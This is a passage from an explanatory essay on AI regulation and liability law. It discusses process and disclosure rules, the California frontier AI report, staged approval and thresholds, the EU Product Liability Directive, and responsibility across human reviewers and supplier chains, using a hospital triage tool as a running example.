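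Companies might also try to overwhelm regulators with favourable research. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society organisations cited more research and legal sources. The researchers found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. But counting citations cannot show which comments influenced a rule, and it leaves out any test results that companies did not disclose.

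### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which governs what developers do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules. But they consider it a reason to adopt process rules now, because those rules help produce the missing evidence and usually cost companies much less.

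They list 15 objectives for such rules. Governments would set up AI institutes and keep a register of advanced systems. Developers would document each system's basic facts and intended behaviour, internal and independent risk assessments, plans for reducing risks, and the system's effects after release. They would also document their security, computing power and any procedure for shutting a system down. Authorities would get these documents in full and the public redacted versions. Courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. The remaining objectives are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and reports of serious incidents.

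By their count in February 2025, the EU fully met nine of the 15 objectives and the UK met only one, by having an AI institute. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined let courts compare documents in this way. California and New York have since passed disclosure laws.

The documents have to be compulsory because companies otherwise have a reason not to write dangers down. An engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design fault may become evidence against the company in a future lawsuit. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about this. If every developer must produce a risk assessment and a court can compare them, a developer that avoids looking for dangers will stand out.

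Critics may object that this paperwork is a burden and could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding work, and that stricter rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. The first answer is reasonable for the large companies they have in mind, but a five-person company that sells triage software would find the same documents much harder to produce.

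More seriously, the 15 objectives leave out what officials should do with the evidence. Risk assessments are useless if they could not change anyone's decision. Bommasani and colleagues' proposed blueprint would help, because officials would choose their responses before the results arrived. The two groups are closer than their dispute suggests, since Bommasani and colleagues also called for more transparency and monitoring, and Casper and colleagues accept that some substantive rules can wait.

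### Rules that lead companies to reveal what they know

Even a long report may reveal little if the company that wrote it has something to hide. The economist Roland Fryer, writing in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2026, considers this the basic challenge of regulation, since a regulator often cannot observe a company's true costs, motives or daily behaviour. Fryer also warns that an Illinois law against discriminatory hiring software is increasing discrimination in practice. Fryer says the legal risk has led some employers to drop algorithms that made better choices than people did.

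A regulator can instead design rules so that a company's choice reveals what it knows. For example, it could let companies either open their systems fully to an approved auditor and have few other duties, or keep the systems secret and pay for all the harm they cause.

Suppose the audit costs £500,000, and a company loses £30 million if the auditor finds a serious flaw. A company with a sound product and a 1% chance of causing £100 million of harm expects to pay £1 million if it chooses secrecy, so it chooses the audit. Another company knows of a flaw that gives its product a 20% chance of causing the same harm. The audit has a 90% chance of finding that flaw, so the company expects to pay £27.5 million if it chooses the audit and £20 million if it chooses secrecy. It therefore chooses secrecy, and the regulator can tell from the two companies' choices which one to watch.

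This works only if companies know how safe their products are. A start-up may not know, and nobody knows the answers to some questions about a complex model. The threat of paying £100 million also means little to a company that has only £2 million.

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask when such rules can keep out every company that breaks a requirement without driving away any that meet it. In their model, the regulator sees only how a system performs. If the law requires more than 80% accuracy, for example, the regulator could charge £80,000 for a licence that lets a company earn £100,000 multiplied by its system's score on the regulator's test. A company whose system is 85% accurate expects to make £5,000, while one whose system is 75% accurate expects to lose £5,000 and has no reason to apply.

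Such a scheme can fail when the law sets several requirements at once. Suppose a triage tool must be more than 80% accurate for both men and women. One model is 95% accurate for men and 70% for women, and another is 70% accurate for men and 95% for women, so both fail. But a company that picks one of the two models at random for each patient would average 82.5% accuracy for each sex and pass.

The company's expected earnings from this mixture are the average of what the two failing models would earn separately, so any licence that makes the mixture profitable also makes at least one of those models profitable. The regulator therefore has to either let in a model that fails or keep out the mixture, which passes. Singh and colleagues prove that, apart from a technical condition, a requirement avoids this problem exactly when every mixture of failing models also fails. A regulator can test a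 checklist for this weakness before adopting it.

### What California learned from tobacco and the internet

When California's governor vetoed SB 1047, he asked three scholars to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. The study produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Rishi Bommasani, one of its two lead writers, had also led the 2024 article. The report counts forecasts, simulations and history as evidence, as well as harms that have already happened. It gives the example of a nuclear weapon, which people know would do great damage without having to watch one explode.

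Much of the history involves ignored warnings. Engineers designed the early internet for a small community of people who trusted one another. Researchers were already calling for better security in the 1970s. In 1988, a student's program, the Morris worm, compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. The weaknesses remained as the internet became commercial, and by then they were hard to remove.

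Tobacco companies privately confirmed that smoking was harmful while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, but the first US rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each packet that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain.

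Bommasani and colleagues conclude that California should "trust but verify". The state would draw on what developers know about their own systems, but require them to publish more of it and have outsiders check it. Whistleblower protection and reports of harm would help reveal what developers missed or left out.

The California report also includes regulatory successes. US regulators can register a pesticide conditionally, reassess it as the science changes and grant exemptions in emergencies. Seat belts save more than 8,900 American lives a year without making cars less useful, although carmakers opposed requiring them and 65% of Americans polled in 1984 opposed laws that made people wear them.

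Bommasani and colleagues warn against taking these comparisons too far. A state can enforce a building code within its borders, while AI crosses them easily. A driver can reduce their own risk by wearing a seat belt, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society.

The choice of cases also favours early action, because the danger turned out to be real in all the cautionary ones. To judge how often early action is a mistake, policymakers would also need cases in which governments restricted a technology and the feared harm never came. The tobacco and oil companies were hiding existing evidence, so their history strongly supports making companies disclose withheld information. It offers much less guidance on restricting a system whose risks even its developer doesn't know.

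### Matching the instrument to the gap

If a company withholds information, the regulator can make the company bear the burden of proof, much as Cofone and Strandburg propose. The regulator would not approve the triage tool until its developer showed how often the tool misses urgent cases.

The same demand can backfire when the gap is unavoidable. Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. If a law required developers to prove that a language model would never give dangerous advice, none could comply, and the law would in effect ban language models without the legislature having debated a ban. A regulator can instead ask for evidence that failures in a specified use occur below a stated rate.

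Staged approval suits gaps that real use can close, as long as the hospital can stop using the tool and doing so stops the harm. In 2015, the FCA introduced regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products on a limited number of customers. More than 50 regulators have since adopted the idea, according to Guerreiro and colleagues. Before the triage pilot starts, its regulator should decide how many patients the pilot needs, which results would end it, and what happens if the results are unclear. Otherwise, hospitals may get used to the tool, and the pilot may become permanent without anyone deciding to approve it.

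When officials do not know which systems deserve attention, they can set a threshold that triggers extra duties. California's SB 53 bases its threshold on the computing power used in training. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues found no solid evidence for the numbers that the US and the EU had chosen. Casper and colleagues agree that computing power can be a poor guide to risk, but think it is good enough for process rules, because a mistake there leads only to some unnecessary paperwork. A mistake does much more harm if the threshold triggers a ban.

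Thresholds also become outdated. Developers can now make a model more capable by giving it more computing power when it answers, but a threshold based on the computing power used in training does not count this. The California report therefore recommends that policymakers be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. For the triage tool, the number of patients it sorts would be a better measure than computing power, and a developer might have to report monthly once the tool had sorted 10,000.

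When knowledge is likely to improve, a decision should have a review or expiry date. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends adaptive governance, in which institutions act on the best evidence they have, state what they are unsure of, monitor the results and revise their controls. A review date leaves the work to the regulator, who may be too busy to do it. If a hospital tool's approval expires after two years, the developer has to return with new evidence, which is useful if the patients or the model have changed. But hospitals can't replace their software every two years, so the regulator should state in advance which results would justify renewal. Restrictions should have dates too, because a ban imposed when nobody could test a tool may no longer be justified once testing is possible.

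A ban is appropriate when the possible harm is severe and irreversible and no affordable test or pilot would reveal it in time. Bengio and colleagues note that such limits are hard to agree on and enforce. The law should state what evidence would be enough to lift the ban, or developers will have little reason to gather it.

Legislators can often ban a dangerous use of a system and still allow its other uses. They might let the triage tool move patients up the queue but forbid hospitals to send anyone home on its advice alone. A flawed tool could still make some patients wait too long, but a doctor or nurse would see them before they left.

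## Who answers for harm that nobody can explain?

Some of the systems that regulators permit will injure people. Suppose a hospital's triage tool gives low priority to a woman having a heart attack. She waits four hours, her heart is permanently damaged, and nobody can say why the tool ranked her so low. To get compensation, she usually has to prove that somebody was careless or that the product was defective, and that this caused her injury. All of this is harder to prove when the ranking came from a black box.

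### Intent, foresight and causation

*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) argues that US law relies on tests designed for people, who leave emails and can answer questions in court. Many of these tests concern intent. A trader is guilty of market manipulation only if they meant to move the price, but a trader whose AI system finds a manipulative strategy by itself may not have meant to. Someone who accuses a public body of unconstitutional discrimination also generally has to prove that it was intentional. If a judge relies on a model that learned its bias from past sentencing decisions, the judge may not have intended to discriminate, and the model has no intent.

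A related problem is that people are normally liable for carelessness only if a reasonable person could have foreseen the harm. Bathaee reasons that if even a model's developer cannot foresee what it will do, a reasonable person can't either.

A claim can also fail because the claimant cannot prove causation. In one of Bathaee's examples, an investment fund lets an AI system choose its shares, and the system buys into a company that has lied about a research project. To win a fraud claim, the fund must prove that it relied on the lie. It can show that the system received figures affected by the lie, but the system may have given those figures no weight.

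Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law has never needed to look inside anyone's mind. Courts routinely infer intent from conduct or attribute an employee's intent to a company, and they could do something similar for AI.

Bathaee's argument about foresight is also too strong. A developer may know from tests that its tool will misjudge about 30 patients in 10,000 without being able to predict which ones, just as a drinks company can't predict which of its bottles will burst.

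Whether causation can be proved depends heavily on record-keeping. Bathaee thinks proof is nearly impossible with a "strong" black box, where experts cannot even roughly rank the factors by importance. But if the hospital has kept the patient's data and the exact version of the tool, which Bathaee calls a snapshot, an expert can change one recorded symptom and rerun the tool to see whether that symptom affected her ranking.

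### What the EU's new directive presumes

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024) covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's own computers or in the cloud (heise online, *EU directive*).

Our patient would have to prove that the tool was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. Under Article 9, once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form.

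If the company fails to disclose that evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the tool was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the tool violated mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

Under Article 10(4), the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient shows that they are likely but faces "excessive difficulties" in proving them, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. So she can't win just by pointing out that the tool is a black box. As evidence, she might use statistics showing that the tool often underrates women's heart attacks, or a cardiologist's opinion that her symptoms were obvious. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

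The company also has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This does not exempt every black box, because a defect can be discovered without being explained. If an ordinary test on past patients would have revealed that the tool underrates women, the defect was discoverable, even though nobody could have traced it through the model's parameters. Because the defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, a developer cannot qualify for it by failing to test.

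EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that by late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's Bundestag has since passed its law, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so patients in countries that miss the deadline may have to wait for the directive's full protection.

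National versions will differ as well. Finland will not allow the defence that a defect could not have been discovered, while Germany keeps it for most products. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have also proposed softer wording than "excessive difficulties", and courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

### The liability law that the EU dropped

The directive would not help our loan applicant, because it compensates individuals for death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not for purely financial losses or lost opportunities. It forbids contracts that exclude a company's liability for injury, but the ban does not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan, a US bank, leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent.

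The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It concerned claims based on fault, where the injured person must normally prove both a careless or deliberate act and its link to the damage. According to the recitals, reproduced by EU Monitor, the opacity of some AI systems can make this excessively difficult. The proposal therefore included a "presumption of causality", which, according to EUbusiness' *AI Liability Directive* (2022), would spare victims from having to explain in detail how a fault led to the damage.

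The proposal had a large gap. According to the think tank cep, it did not apply where an AI system had only provided information for a decision. If a loan officer had read the model's score and then refused our applicant, the applicant would probably have had to rely on the ordinary rules.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament in which Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. But fines under the AI Act go to public authorities, not to the injured person.

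The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 have made the liability gap more obvious. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, describes lawmakers' concern that neither the public nor businesses are fully protected when AI companies' experiments cause harm. Only individuals can claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive, so a company whose systems an agent had damaged could not use it. The developer could also argue that it had never placed the model on the market.

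### One injury under three rules

Suppose our patient's losses total €400,000. She could sue the tool's developer under a fault rule, under a rule that presumes a defect, or under full strict liability, where the developer pays for any injury the tool causes, defective or not. Lawyers also call the EU directive strict because it does not require fault, but it does require a defect. The chances and costs below are invented.

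| Rule | What she must show | Chance of winning | Her cost of evidence | Expected gain from suing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Carelessness that caused the injury | 20% | €150,000 | −€70,000 |
| Presumed defect | That a defect and a causal link are likely | 60% | €30,000 | €210,000 |
| Full strict liability | That the tool caused the injury | 85% | €20,000 | €320,000 |

Under the fault rule, she bears the cost of the missing information, because she would have to pay experts to investigate a model that the developer knows far better. On average, she would lose money by suing. If the court presumes a defect, the developer has to pay unless it can produce evidence that the tool was not defective. Under full strict liability, the developer pays even if it can prove that the tool was as safe as anyone could expect.

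The rules also affect whether the developer looks for the flaw. Suppose the tool injures ten patients like her each year, and a €1 million study would find a way to prevent five of those injuries, saving patients €2 million a year. Under the fault rule, the developer saves nothing because nobody sues. It saves about €1.2 million a year if courts presume a defect and €1.7 million under full strict liability, so the study pays for itself within a year either way. If the study cost €1.5 million, it would pay for itself within a year only under full strict liability.

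This example assumes that every injured patient knows the tool was involved and sues. If only one in ten does, the developer saves at most €170,000 a year under any of the rules and may not pay for the study. In the UnitedHealth case, fewer than one in 500 patients appealed. Having hospitals tell patients when a tool has ranked them may therefore improve safety as much as changing the burden of proof. A fault rule can also work better than in this example if courts treat a failure to test as careless.

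Even under full strict liability, the patient must show that the tool made a difference. If it misses 30 urgent cases in 10,000, and nurses working alone would miss 25 of the same 30, only the other five patients, or one in six, would have been seen sooner without it. The patient needs evidence that she is one of those five, such as a record of symptoms that nurses almost never miss.

A presumption also doesn't supply facts that nobody has. Bathaee points out that shifting the burden of proof only moves the same problem to the other side. Shifting it can still be the better choice, because the developer decides what to test and record before anyone gets hurt, while the patient can only look for evidence afterwards.

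### Prices, insurance and harm that money cannot repair

Companies will pass on much of the cost of liability. If the developer expects to pay €3.4 million a year for ten injuries and its tool sorts 200,000 patients a year, this adds €17 per patient. Most of that cost already exists, because under the fault rule the injured patients would bear it themselves. But fees for lawyers and experts add to it, and a hospital that can't afford the higher price may give up a tool that prevents more injuries than it causes.

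Holding software to a stricter liability rule than staff can also distort the choice between them. If hospitals are liable for a nurse's mistake only when the nurse was careless, but developers are liable for every injury their tools cause, the tool will look more expensive even where it is safer.

Bathaee objects that developers cannot take precautions or buy suitable insurance against harm they can't foresee. But insurers can cover accidents they can't predict individually if they can estimate how often accidents happen and what they cost. The greater difficulty is that a model repeats its mistakes. An insurer that covers 1,000 unrelated drivers can expect a fairly steady number of crashes, while one that covers 1,000 hospitals using the same model may have no claims for years and then receive hundreds at once. DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, points out in *Product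 liability extended* that the new rules have no liability ceilings, which makes such a year even more expensive.

Unclear rules can also make insurance difficult. The European Commission argued for its abandoned proposal partly by saying that courts would otherwise adapt old rules case by case, and businesses would be unable to assess and insure their exposure. The presumptions in the new directive may cause some of the same uncertainty. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the Commission to explain how courts should interpret them. The directive requires the Commission to report by December 2030 on the availability of insurance.

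Large companies can survive a big damages award more easily than start-ups, so Bathaee fears that strict liability would keep new competitors out. Exempting small companies would remove that barrier, but at their victims' expense. The directive instead lets victims claim from both the manufacturer and a small supplier whose software caused the damage, while allowing the manufacturer to agree not to recover its costs from the supplier.

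Money cannot restore a life, and some companies could not pay for the harm they cause. The directive lets countries use compensation schemes when a liable company is insolvent. These schemes help victims but do little to make companies careful beforehand. For severe and irreversible harm, liability can only supplement tests, pilots and bans.

Huberman raises a difficulty for the view that liability law exists to make wrongdoers repair the harm they cause. If a machine learns from experience, the harm may not be traceable to a wrongful act by its designer, manufacturer or user. A compensation fund could pay the victim without blaming anyone. But if every developer paid the same amount into it, none would save money by making its tool safer, so contributions would need to rise with each developer's record of injuries.

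### Can a human reviewer take responsibility?

A hospital might avoid some of these problems by having a nurse approve every ranking. Bathaee thinks existing law works reasonably well when a person makes the final decision, because a court can ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the system. Blindly relying on a system they don't understand may even be evidence of recklessness. For systems that act alone, Bathaee would ask whether their creators and users carefully tested, limited and monitored them, and would reserve strict liability for the most dangerous uses.

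But a person who approves a decision may not notice an error in it. Michigan's MiDAS fraud findings were wrong less often when staff took part, though staff may have handled different kinds of cases. Staff still missed about 9,900 wrong findings. The FCA's loan experiment also suggests that giving reviewers an explanation is not enough to ensure they notice errors, although it tested members of the public, not trained staff.

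Errors are also rare in a good system, which makes them hard to catch. If the triage tool makes 30 mistakes in 10,000 rankings, a nurse sees about one mistake in every 333 cases. Suppose the nurse catches half the mistakes but wrongly overrules 1% of correct rankings. The nurse would then fix 15 rankings and spoil about 100. This might still be worthwhile if the nurse can only move patients up the queue, since a short extra wait for others usually does less harm than a missed heart attack.

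Reviewers are most useful when they have information the model lacks. A nurse can see that a patient is grey and sweating, but a loan officer who sees only the model's score and the form it was based on has little basis for disagreeing. Reviewers also need enough time and the authority to overrule the system. A hospital can test its review process by adding 50 known mistakes to the queue during a drill. If the nurses catch only 20, the hospital should not call their approval a safeguard.

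*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, had doubts about relying on human reviewers. They suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important. A senior manager might then answer for the system's error rate, the staffing of the review and the decision to keep using the system. This is fairer than blaming a nurse who had 20 seconds to check a ranking, and the manager has the power to fix the problem.

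### Responsibility along a chain of suppliers

Our patient may not know whom to sue. One company may have trained the underlying model, another may have turned it into a triage tool, and a third may run it in the cloud, while the hospital decides which scores count as urgent. Jankov and Piernot observe in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence it needs. Business systems may record what went into an AI service and what came out, but not the model version, the instructions it received, the documents it looked up or the thresholds that turned its output into a decision.

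Each company can then plausibly blame another. The model's developer can say it never intended the model for triage, the tool's supplier can say the model changed without warning, and the hospital can say it followed the manual. Some of these failures are foreseeable. In Northeastern University's *Who is at fault*, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues identify one that arises when developers do not tell buyers about the many ways a system can fail to recognise real-world objects.

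Under the Product Liability Directive, the patient can avoid much of this dispute. She can claim from the company that sells the tool under its own name, even if the defect came from a component the company built into it. She can also claim from the component's manufacturer. If several companies are liable for the same damage, a court can make any one of them pay the full amount, and that company can then try to recover money from the others. The hospital's mistakes do not reduce what the tool's manufacturer owes her. If the hospital substantially modified the tool without the manufacturer's involvement, the hospital may also count as a manufacturer.

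The companies still have to divide the cost, but they can agree on much of the split by contract before anything goes wrong. Reed Smith advises companies to agree on who is responsible for safety updates and to secure access to the information they would need to defend a claim. For the triage tool, the hospital could require notice before any change to the model, a list of known weaknesses and a saved copy of each version. To keep these promises, the supplier would need the same ones from the model's developer.

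It can also be unclear who is responsible within a company. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires developers to assign four responsibilities for the most serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the people who hold them must also get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without that requirement, a company could name someone just to take the blame.

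Contracts cannot supply records that nobody kept, and Article 9 covers only evidence that the defendant has. A developer that never logged its tool's rankings has no rankings to disclose, although the patient may still benefit from the presumption for complex products. The AI Act will generally require deployers to keep logs for six months, which is also too short for these claims. Under the directive, a patient has three years to sue after she learns of the damage, the defect and who is liable, usually up to a limit of ten years after the product reached the market. A hospital and its suppliers should therefore agree to keep the relevant logs and model versions for about as long as patients can sue.
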